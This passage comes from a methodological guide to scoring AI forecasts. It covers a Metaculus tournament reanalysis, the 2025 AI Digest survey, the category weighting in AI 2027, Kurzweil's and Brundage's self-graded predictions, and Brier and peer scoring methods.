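| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
| Number of publications | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 |
| All questions | 69 | 44 | 36 to 51 |

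The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and publications, and these errors largely cancelled out. Someone who saw only the bottom row might have trusted the crowd's forecasts of computing power, which were far too high. The economic forecasts also tended to be too high, but their interval includes 50.

Prieto thought the results were consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while attention and practical effects lagged behind. But he gave several reasons to doubt this. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the leading machines have no graphics chips. Over a six-month period, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT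 and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards.

The largest misses were on two questions about how much performance the best graphics chips would offer per dollar. For January 2022, the crowd's median forecast was 68.8 points per dollar, and the actual figure was 23.2. Prieto attributed the difference to a temporary rise in prices caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Excluding these two questions raises the average percentile for computing power from 24 to 30.

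### How firm the benchmark result is

A percentile measures how surprised the crowd should have been by a result, so even a small miss can rank high if the forecast was narrow. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the crowd's median for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. That result fell at the 97th percentile because the crowd had put half of its probability between 57.3 and 57.6. No benchmark score beat the median forecast by more than about 8%. The crowd seems to have assumed that a record that had stood for a while would keep standing, so its mistake was overconfidence at least as much as pessimism.

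The 32 benchmark questions also overlap. They cover only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates, and a breakthrough on one measure can affect all of its questions. If each measure counts as one observation, the average percentile is still about 62, but the 95% interval widens to 45–79, which includes 50.

Two questions about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* have a large effect on this calculation. The best score on both dates was 43,791, the lowest value the questions allowed. A forecast can't put any probability below the bottom of its range, so the percentile was 0 whatever the crowd forecast. On the first question, the crowd's median was within 4% of the result. Leaving the game out raises the average over the remaining 12 measures to 67, with an interval from 53 to 81. The conclusion that the crowd underestimated benchmarks therefore depends on whether the verifier includes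 this game. Leaving it out is reasonable, because forecasts could be wrong in only one direction, but organisers should decide on such exclusions before they see the result.

In Prieto's figures, the actual value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile in 14 of the 38 cases where the forecast was too optimistic, or 37%. This is more often than the roughly 20% expected from a calibrated crowd. But most of the 38 values fell between the 10th and 50th percentiles, which contradicts Prieto's statement that they were more likely to fall below the 10th.

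In the discussion under the post, a Metaculus employee asked how likely the bias was to be real. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had so far underestimated benchmark progress, but considered the evidence for the other categories much weaker. He didn't assume that the bias would continue, because forecasters may have learned from it. Metaculus then opened a question on the average percentile of future benchmark results. This is a much better test than reanalyzing the old data, because the category and the expected direction of the error were recorded before the results were known.

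The employee also objected to comparing the tournament forecasts' average logarithmic score of 0.70 with the average of 2.17 for all questions about quantities on Metaculus. On this version of the scale, higher is better, and a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range scores 0. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is rare on the site, so the comparison is between long-range forecasts about AI and shorter-range ones about everything else.

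Only about 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread, but this is not a bad sign. As the employee pointed out, even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the eleven possible totals only two-thirds of the time.

An earlier tournament had 34 resolved questions, 11 of them about quantities, which was too few for this kind of analysis. It showed no overall bias, and Prieto didn't draw conclusions about its categories.

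### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 covered benchmarks, risk levels, company revenue and public opinion, and 421 people took part. The forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' own median estimates. The table shows the seven questions with numerical answers, as reported by Epoch AI. The fifth column divides the predicted change by the actual change, so a figure below 1 means forecasters underestimated the change.

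| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted ÷ actual change | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 58% |
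| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 | 73% |

Forecasters expected too little change on five of the seven questions. The average of the fifth column is 1.65, which suggests they expected 65% too much change, but the public opinion question alone pulls it above 1. The median, 0.94, describes most of the questions better but doesn't show the large error on revenue.

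The benchmarks average 0.90, the best result of any category. Epoch AI judged the forecasters mostly right on benchmarks, except on Cybench. That verdict is a little generous after the later correction to OSWorld, since two of the five forecasts now miss by more than 12 percentage points. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that many underestimated Cybench because they expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

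The FrontierMath forecast also combined opposite errors, although its overall median of 40% almost exactly matched the result. The median was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3, which scored far above the previous best, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

**Risk levels.** The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas.

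| Area | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium? | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high? | 40% | Annulled | None |

The average score over the three scored questions is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. Without the question on chemical and biological risks, the average is 0.14, so that one question determines whether forecasters look good or bad in this category. The three "yes" answers are also weak evidence that forecasters were too cautious, because all three events would happen about 12% of the time if the forecasters' probabilities were right and the events were independent.

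**Revenue.** The result was almost twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, counting only OpenAI and Anthropic. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from that later estimate. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

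Another possible reason is that respondents confused annualised revenue with the year's total. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. The survey also stated the starting figure as annualised revenue, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have used the right quantity.

**Public concern.** The forecast of 2% was more than three times the outcome of 0.625%. That outcome is uncertain, since it amounts to about six people in a poll of 1,000 and the exact figure depends on which months one averages. Still, 2% was well above any poll result.

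Epoch AI groups revenue and public concern as real-world effects and calls the forecasting record on them mixed. Averaging the two errors as ratios makes the forecasts look about 30% too high, which is badly wrong for both questions. It is better to report them separately, each as a single case.

### What the survey's intervals and respondents can show

Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 906 valid ranges, about 77% did contain it, which looks like good calibration. By question, however, the share runs from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. (The OSWorld share was probably calculated before the correction to the result.)

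This evidence is weaker than the number 906 makes it look. All 111 revenue ranges were about the same outcome, so a single surprise could make most of them wrong. The survey has seven observations for measuring calibration, and they aren't fully independent, since scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together. The people who gave ranges may also have been unrepresentative. On RE-Bench, for example, only 149 of 380 respondents gave a valid one.

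Every question was optional, so different people answered different categories. RE-Bench had 380 answers and revenue had 317. That difference is unlikely to explain the large error on revenue, but a careful comparison would include only people who answered both.

The results apply to a particular group of respondents, whom AI Digest found mainly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. When Epoch AI compared this half with the rest on the benchmark questions, those who expected a later date did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

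The survey's revenue question and Prieto's economic indicators both belong under "economics", but they measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that forecasters switched from optimism to pessimism. The survey's question was about the revenue of three AI companies. Prieto's questions covered things like the share prices of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the American stock market, which depend on interest rates and investors' moods. Several of his forecasts also came due during or after the stock market slump of 2022.

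### Weighting the categories of AI 2027

A report's overall result depends on how much weight each category gets. The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions from its scenario *AI 2027*, 7 of them about computing power. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

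An example with invented paces shows where the gap comes from. Only the 15 predictions and the 7 for computing power are real.

| Category | Predictions | Average pace | Weight if predictions count equally | Weight if categories count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 7 | 1.00 | 47% | 25% |
| AI abilities | 4 | 0.55 | 27% | 25% |
| Revenue and valuation | 2 | 0.80 | 13% | 25% |
| Uplift | 2 | 0.20 | 13% | 25% |
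| **Overall pace** | 15 | | **0.75** | **0.64** |

The AI Futures Project reports that computing power grew at close to the predicted pace, so giving it more weight raises the total. If the seven real predictions averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce the published mean of 75%.

The choice matters because the AI Futures Project used the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates. Dividing the 21 and 33 months that the scenario allowed for the start and end of takeoff by each of the four figures gives:

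| Method | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| By category, highest | 66% | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 outcomes can therefore put the end of takeoff almost a year and a half earlier or later.

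The project preferred to report accuracy by category because it considers computing power less central than the other measures. Most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can track those abilities directly. This is a sensible reason. Seven predictions about computing power also aren't independent tests, since one company's decision to build more data centres could affect several of them.

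Weighting categories equally can also give too much weight to predictions that are hard to grade. In the invented example, each uplift prediction counts three and a half times as much as each prediction about computing power, although uplift is the hardest quantity to measure. One reader of the grading pointed out that in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, individual users' estimates of their speed-up ranged from 30% to 700%.

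The AI Futures Project explained its weighting when it published the grades, when it already knew how each choice would affect the total. But it also published the results of the other method, and the method it chose made its own scenario look less accurate. A verifier should be more suspicious of a forecaster who publishes only the more favorable result.

### Choosing categories before the outcomes

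Forecasters should assign each question to a category and record the weights when they register it, because even a small reassignment later can change a conclusion. In Prieto's data, the two questions on graphics chips counted as computing power, but the misses came from prices, so one could argue for moving them to economics. Moving them would raise the average percentile for computing power from 24 to 30 and lower the one for economics from 37 to 31. The interval for economics would then run from about 15 to 47, which excludes 50, so the category would show a clear bias that it doesn't show under the original assignment.

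If a question could fit two categories, its record should list one as the main category. A report may show the question under both, as Metaculus does with its labels, but then the category counts add up to more than the total number of questions, and the overall score must count the question only once.

Each category needs its own count, baseline and interval. The JWGFVR guide, on the website of the Australian research centre CAWCR, warns that pooling results can hide variations and lists bootstrapping among the usual ways to calculate intervals. To bootstrap a category of 20 questions, the verifier draws 20 of them at random, allowing repeats, calculates the score, and does this several thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these scores. If several questions concern the same benchmark, the verifier should draw whole benchmarks instead of single questions.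 Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, as it was for the tournament.

Small categories produce intervals too wide to be useful. If the squared gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over ten questions is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction, a range that could include both a very good forecaster and one who does no better than a coin flip. With 40 questions, the uncertainty falls to about 0.06. A category with one question has no interval, so the report should give only the forecast and the result.

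A verifier who splits a forecasting record in enough ways will eventually find a pattern that is due to chance. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* correlated the crowd's Brier score on AI questions with 17 features of the questions, such as their length and number of forecasters. One correlation was significant at the usual 5% level. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 58% chance of at least one such result.

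Prieto's split is safer than that because his four categories followed from the questions' subjects, and the three other than benchmarks each differed from benchmarks with a p-value below 0.01. The usual 5% standard, corrected for three comparisons, requires a p-value below about 0.017. This correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the repeated benchmarks.

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters' predictions were too low for Cybench and for chemical and biological risks. Epoch AI suggests that in both cases they overestimated companies' reluctance to report dangerous abilities. Grouped with the two other risk ratings that went up, these results might suggest that forecasters underestimate dangerous abilities as a category, but the same results can't also confirm it. To test the idea, a verifier would have to define "dangerous abilities" now and apply the definition to questions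 that nobody can yet answer.

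## Counting and presenting the forecasts that failed

Suppose a forecaster has published 40 forecasts about AI. So far 12 have come true, 5 have turned out partly true and 8 have failed. A judge has annulled 3, and the other 12 are still open. There are at least four arithmetically correct ways to describe this record.

| Description | Calculation | What it does with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| "60% right" | 12 ÷ (12 + 8) | Leaves out the partly true forecasts |
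| "68% right" | (12 + 5) ÷ 25 | Counts partly true as right |
| "30% right" | 12 ÷ 40 | Treats open and annulled forecasts as if they weren't right |
| "Only 20% wrong" | 8 ÷ 40 | Treats open and annulled forecasts as if they weren't wrong |

The last two figures mislead most, because they divide by 40 although only 25 forecasts have a verdict. This makes "30% right" unfair to the forecaster and "only 20% wrong" too generous. The forecaster could also immediately cut the second figure to 10% by publishing 40 new forecasts about the year 2040.

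The figure "68% right" misleads anyone who takes it to mean that 17 forecasts came true. "60% right" is accurate as a share of the clear verdicts, but it gives the forecaster a reason to call failures "partly true". Relabeling 4 of the 8 failures this way would raise the figure to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

The best denominator is the 25 forecasts with a verdict. Of these, 48% came true, 20% were partly true and 32% failed. The report should give the 3 annulled and 12 open forecasts next to those shares, so readers can check how much excluding them affects the results. For example, counting all 3 annulled forecasts as failures would raise the failure rate to 39% (11 of 28).

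Even this denominator can inflate the success rate of a forecaster who predicts that things will happen by a certain date, because such forecasts can come true before the deadline but can't fail until it passes. Suppose 4 of the 12 successes have deadlines that are still in the future. Then only 21 forecasts have reached their deadlines, and 8 of those (38%) came true. A verifier should report this figure too.

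### Which statements belong in the count

Taylor judged twelve forecasts about 2025, each by a different person.

| Verdict | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 |
| Partially correct | 1 |
| False | 6 |
| False, but close | 1 |
| Mostly false | 1 |
| False in the relevant sense | 1 |
| Likely false | 1 |

Ten of the twelve forecasts, or 83%, were false in some sense. Moving the four qualified verdicts into the "partially correct" row would make half the forecasts count as at least partly right. The "false, but close" forecast should stay among the failures, with a note that it was close, because the DeepSeek model that scored about as well as o3 came out a quarter too late.

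Taylor rated one forecast "likely false" because the evidence was uncertain. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had thought that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would probably arrive in 2025. Taylor saw no strong sign that it had. But such an ability could exist without anyone having used it, so a stricter judge might have annulled the forecast.

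The 83% failure rate shouldn't be generalized to all AI forecasters. Taylor describes her yearly collection of new forecasts as a convenience sample, and she warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Nine of the ten false forecasts overestimated AI progress. In the tenth, from 2023, Taylor herself underestimated how well language models would handle a certain kind of word puzzle. The one correct forecast came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would manage more than four tasks on an agreed list.

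One forecast from each of twelve people also can't show how good any of them is at forecasting. To judge one forecaster, the verifier has to collect every forecast that person made in a stated place and period, and say where the search ended.

Some statements in such a search need careful handling. Among the forecasts that Taylor collected for later years are several that a careless verifier could easily count as failures:

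- Ege Erdil called the full automation of remote work within ten years plausible, but gave it only about a 30% chance. If it doesn't happen, he leaned the right way.
- Dwarkesh Patel gave 2028 as his median date for an AI that can do his small business's taxes. A well-calibrated forecaster's medians turn out too early about half the time, so the verifier should enter this as a 50% forecast.
- METR wrote that AI systems would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend of the past six years continued. If the trend breaks, there is nothing to judge.

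A statement that no outcome could contradict shouldn't be counted. Marcus added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of the tasks. Any result would have been consistent with that remark, so it can't count as a second success for him.

### Defences of a failed forecast

In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock tracked whether experts' forecasts came true and studied how those who were wrong defended their beliefs. The same defences appear in arguments about AI, and each is sometimes fair.

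| Defence | When it is fair | When it rescues a failed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | The original forecast stated the condition | The forecaster adds the condition afterwards |
| An outside shock intervened | It explains the error, and the verdict stands | The forecaster wants the failure struck out |
| It almost happened | A measurement shows how close it came | The closeness rests on guesses about what might have been |
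| Only the timing was off | The event has since happened, and the record gives the delay | The event still hasn't happened, or people needed the date |
| Nobody can predict such things | The forecaster gave a probability close to the base rate | The forecaster had said 95% |
| It was the right mistake to make | It justifies taking precautions | It excuses an inflated probability |
| Something unlikely happened | The forecaster's other forecasts at that probability failed about as often as they should | They failed much more often |

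The first defence can change a verdict only if the condition was in the original wording. The others can explain why a forecast failed, and the record should have space for them, but the forecast is still false. A forecast without conditions already covers shocks, because the forecaster could have lowered the probability to allow for them.

Applying the same leniency to every forecaster helps test the defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing. Suppose one person says that a machine will exist by 2009, another says that it won't, and it appears in 2012. If being three years out makes the first forecast "essentially correct", then both people were right even though they contradicted each other. A forecaster who wants credit for near misses should also list the forecasts that only just came true.

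Tetlock's experts also misremembered their own forecasts in their favour. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that many claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Some people therefore need no excuse for a failed forecast, because they sincerely believe they were right. Keeping the original probability next to the verdict guards against such errors.

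### Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' grades

Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 of them and graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He added the first two groups and reported a combined 86%.

Luu, in *futurist predictions*, notes that others often repeat this figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called it "stunning". Diamandis isn't independent of Kurzweil, since they co-founded Singularity University. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another of Kurzweil's counts for the same book, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 ten years off and 1 wrong.

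In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered, and one of them graded every statement. A separate group graded the predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

| Grading | Statements | Graders | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable |
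|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's shorter count | 108 | Kurzweil | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil's count of 2010 | 147 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | Nine people | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia | 172 | A separate group | 30% | 13% | 57% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all the grades they gave, so a statement that several people graded counts several times. To check whether the busiest graders had swayed the result, Armstrong averaged each person's grades before combining them, and the result barely changed. "In between" also covers two different grades, Kurzweil's "partially correct" and the volunteers' "cannot decide".

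The number of statements explains little of the gap, so most of it must come from the grading. If volunteers had rejected all 25 extra statements and agreed with Kurzweil about the rest, he would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

Kurzweil's scale has three grades for predictions that are right to some degree and one for those that are wrong. He also read his own words generously. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got "close to a dozen" by counting the gadgets in a person's pockets and the computer and printer on their desk, and noting that many of these contain more than one computer. He expected chips with several processing cores to take the total past twelve very soon, and graded the prediction essentially correct. One reader of Armstrong's results objected that a chip with several cores is still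 one computer.

The timing defence explains the "essentially correct" group. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When a critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", he replied that the prediction was off by a few years, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. By his own account, that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the world's fastest in 2010. Both men had a point, because when something grows exponentially, a delay of a few years can also be a very large shortfall at the deadline. A record of the forecast should include both the delay and the shortfall.

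Kurzweil made the same argument about a bet. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 over whether a computer would by 2029 pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win if a machine first passed in 2033, but says his own vision would still have been essentially correct, because sceptics like Kapor imply that he is wrong by centuries. That is a fair argument about whose view of AI was better, but the forecast "by 2029" would still be false, with a delay of four years.

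Kurzweil also had a reasonable complaint about his critics, because a list of someone's worst failures is as selective as a list of their best successes. One commentator listed three of his accurate predictions and five false ones, which makes him look 38% right, and ignored more than 130 others.

Volunteers make mistakes too. Readers suggested that some volunteers may not have known about the latest products, and that vague wording hurts a forecaster when the graders are less charitable than he is. The gap of 12 percentage points between the two groups' favourable shares suggests how much the results depend on the graders, but neither group's share came near 86%. Armstrong had graded ten predictions chosen at random, and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he couldn't classify.

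Splitting a prediction into parts also affects the success rate. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counted as two predictions, this gives a 50% success rate, although the half marked true predicted only that most local roads would not change. Someone who counted the whole sentence as one prediction would probably mark it false.

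Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The claim about self-assessment is much better supported than the claim about forecasting. Armstrong argued that getting even 30% right is well above chance for predictions this specific, but when readers asked what the chance rate was, he said there was no decent way to establish one.

He repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The statement volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which many people would have expected without a theory of technology.

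The volunteers had to judge the world as it was in 2019. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and lessons would be online that year, but it was the pandemic that moved them online in 2020. A grader who used 2020 would have credited him with two successes that had little to do with advances in technology.

### Brundage's review of his 2017 forecasts

On 4 January 2017, Brundage published most of his forecasts for the year in one blog post, with a probability for each. A year later, he went through 13 forecasts in order in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He marked seven true and four false, excluded one and left one open. For each, he quoted or explained what he had meant, described what happened and said how he reached his verdict.

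Brundage also consulted Marc Bellemare about systems that play old Atari video games, and Sebastian Ruder about transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. Brundage had predicted "something really impressive" in transfer learning. Ruder thought experts would agree that the field had made significant progress but would struggle to agree on any single achievement, so Brundage marked the forecast false.

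Brundage ruled against himself when his wording was unclear. He had forecast that deep learning would bring progress on the strategy game StarCraft, and said he expected one of the top three programs in an annual competition to use it. The program that did came fourth. He could have claimed success by pointing to progress on parts of the game, because he hadn't said whether the top-three result was essential. He treated it as essential and recorded the near miss in a comment.

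His three forecasts of median and mean Atari scores came true, but he cautioned that the system behind the median result used far more computing power than earlier ones. Its median score was 434% of a professional game tester's, within the range he had predicted. The best result he knew of with resources comparable to those of earlier systems was 223%. He hadn't set a limit on computing power, so the forecasts count as true. Readers who think a limit was implied can mark all three false, which would worsen his Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

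Readers can make such changes because Brundage published the whole calculation. One of the twelve terms in his formula is, by mistake, the forecast he had said he was excluding. Without it, the score is 0.21 rather than the 0.22 he reported.

Brundage gave a 95% chance that no human-level AI would appear in 2017, and he called that forecast a "freebie". He said his forecast that no human would defeat the Go program AlphaGo looked like another in retrospect. Without these two, his score would be 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. They belong in the record because he published them with the others, but readers should know how much they improve his score.

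He then looked for patterns among his errors. He had done best when he extended a measured trend, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a subject was. All four failures came from expecting too much progress. He pointed out that this was partly due to the form of the forecasts, since one such as "over 120%" has no upper limit and can fail only if progress is too slow.

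Even this review contains one of the defences Tetlock described. Brundage wrote that he would rather be slightly on the high side because underestimating progress is riskier than overestimating it. That is a good reason to prepare early, but not to state 70% when one believes 60%, because people who face different risks need the forecaster's actual estimate.

### A miss at 20% and a miss at 95%

Brundage could calculate a score because he had stated probabilities. Taylor judged twelve forecasts, and eleven of them can only be marked right or wrong because they gave no probability. The remaining forecast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025.

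If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.04, compared with 0.90 for an event that was given a 95% chance and didn't happen. A list of "failed predictions" that includes both counts the first as a blunder, even though it was a sensible judgement.

The invented record at the start had 12 forecasts that came true and 8 that failed. Suppose their probabilities were as follows.

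| Stated probability | Forecasts | Did not happen | Expected not to happen | Share of the total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 16% |
| 70% | 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 45% |
| 95% | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 39% |

A well-calibrated forecaster should expect six of the eight failures. The other two are a problem because they were forecast at 95%, and a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of six such forecasts only about 3% of the time. These two misses account for nearly two-fifths of the total penalty.

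One of the events that happened also counts against the forecaster. It was one of four given a 20% chance, and its squared gap is 0.64, far more than the other three combined. If a forecast is "right" when it falls on the correct side of 50%, the forecaster was right 14 times out of 20, so this record could also be described as "70% right".

Counting failed forecasts also helps readers judge whether bad luck is a plausible excuse. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts are 90% confident, the event happens only about 70% of the time. Any one of those experts could blame a single miss on luck, but as a group they missed about three times as often as their confidence implied, so luck is a poor explanation for most of the excess misses.

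### A table that keeps the failures in view

A good table lists all forecasts, including annulled and open ones, in order of publication, so that failures aren't collected at the bottom or on another page. If the judge changes a verdict, the old one stays visible with the date of the change. Brooks does much of this in his yearly reviews, such as *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01* (2023), though some of the early verdicts he gave in 2026 would need the label "provisional".

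The wording column should contain the forecaster's own words, even when they are awkward. Graphs should also be reproduced as published, including the wrongly drawn one in *AI 2027*. Explanations such as "fourth place instead of third" go in the reasons column, where they can inform the reader without changing the verdict.

Here is Brundage's record in that form, as of 4 January 2018. The percentages for Atari and Labyrinth (a set of three-dimensional game tasks) compare AI scores with human scores. The AlphaGo forecast used the word "ever", so strictly it had no deadline and could only be judged true so far.

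| Original words | Probability | Deadline | Verdict | Reason | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari: "median scores will be between 300 and 500%" | 80% | End of 2017 | True | 434%, with much more computing power than before | 0.04 |
| Atari median: "at the higher end of this, that is, 400-500%" | 60% | End of 2017 | True | The same result | 0.16 |
| Atari: "mean scores to be between 1500% and 4000%" | 60% | End of 2017 | True | Several results above 1500%, with more data than usual | 0.16 |
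| "there will still be no broadly human-level AI" | 95% | End of 2017 | True | No such system appeared | 0.00 |
| Game *Montezuma's Revenge*: "the score will be over 120%" | 70% | End of 2017 | **False** | No system did it reliably | 0.49 |
| Labyrinth: "both mean and median will be superhuman" | 60% | End of 2017 | True | 165% and 133.5%, on the original 13 tasks | 0.16 |
| "Something really impressive in transfer learning will be achieved" | 70% | End of 2017 | **False** | An outside expert saw no single achievement that stood out | 0.49 |
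| Two named methods "will help with this" | 60% | End of 2017 | Annulled | Depended on the forecast above | None |
| Speech recognition: "greater than human results", on most recognised benchmarks | 60% | End of 2017 | **False** | Noise, accents and several speakers still caused trouble | 0.36 |
| AlphaGo: surprised if a human "ever" defeats it in a five-game match | 90% | None | True so far | It beat the champion Ke Jie 3–0 | 0.01 |
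| StarCraft: "one of the 3 top performing bots to use deep learning" | 60% | 2017 competition | **False** | The fourth-placed program used it | 0.36 |
| "Professional StarCraft player beaten by AI system" (wording from the review) | 50% | End of 2018 | Open | Not yet due | None |
| Match an earlier Atari system's score "using 5% as much data" | 70% | End of 2017 | True | Read from a published graph; Bellemare agreed after some doubt | 0.09 |
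| **All 13 forecasts** | | | **7 true, 4 false, 1 annulled, 1 open** | | **Average of 11: 0.21** |

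## Comparing one forecaster with another

Brundage's forecasts for 2017 and the AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 that Levermore scored both earned a Brier score of 0.21, but that doesn't make them equally good. Brundage forecast a single year, chose his own questions and included two very easy ones, while the researchers forecast five and a half years ahead, on milestones that the survey's organisers had chosen. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that an average Brier score can make people look more or less expert depending on which events they choose to forecast.

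### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs the same questions, the same information date (the last day each forecaster could follow the news), a rule for skipped questions and a baseline. Suppose Carla answers ten easy questions and ten hard ones, with average Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.24. Dev answers only the easy ones and averages 0.06. Carla's overall average of 0.14 is worse than Dev's, even though she did better on the questions they both answered.

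| What the verifier compares | Carla | Dev | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything each person answered | 0.14 | 0.06 | Dev |
| The ten questions both answered | 0.04 | 0.06 | Carla |
| All twenty, with a skipped question counted as 50% | 0.14 | 0.155 | Carla |

Dev's published average is less than half of Carla's, although she did better on the questions they both answered. Counting each question he skipped as a 50% forecast gives him a worse score than he deserves if he would have answered well, and a better one if he would have been confidently wrong. Either rule is defensible, but the organiser has to choose one before anyone forecasts.

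A few days of extra news can decide a close comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two prediction-market prices for each of 3,175 questions, one ten days older than the other. The older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767, so ten days of news improved the score by about 0.008. For comparison, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters led the best AI model by 0.020.

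The comparison still needs a baseline, because the better of two forecasters may do worse than "nothing changes".

### Scoring against others on the same question

When people have answered different questions, one remedy is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus does this with its peer score:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p for everyone else),

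where p is the probability that a person gave to what happened. This uses the version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better, so a positive peer score means that the forecaster did better than the others on average. Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | ln p | Average of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 90% | −0.105 | −0.636 | +53.1 |
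| Boris | 70% | −0.357 | −0.511 | +15.4 |
| Chen | 40% | −0.916 | −0.231 | −68.5 |

The three scores add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. If a result surprises everyone, they all get poor logarithmic scores, but their peer scores still average zero. Forecasters therefore aren't penalised for attempting hard questions.

The peer score depends on the opponents. If Alma had also said 40%, Boris would have scored +56.0 for the same 70% forecast. The scores of people who answered different questions are therefore comparable only if their opponents were about equally good. On the main Metaculus site, the crowd's median forecast averages a peer score of 14.8. Metaculus warns that a good score in its contests for AI programs doesn't mean the same as a good score on the site.

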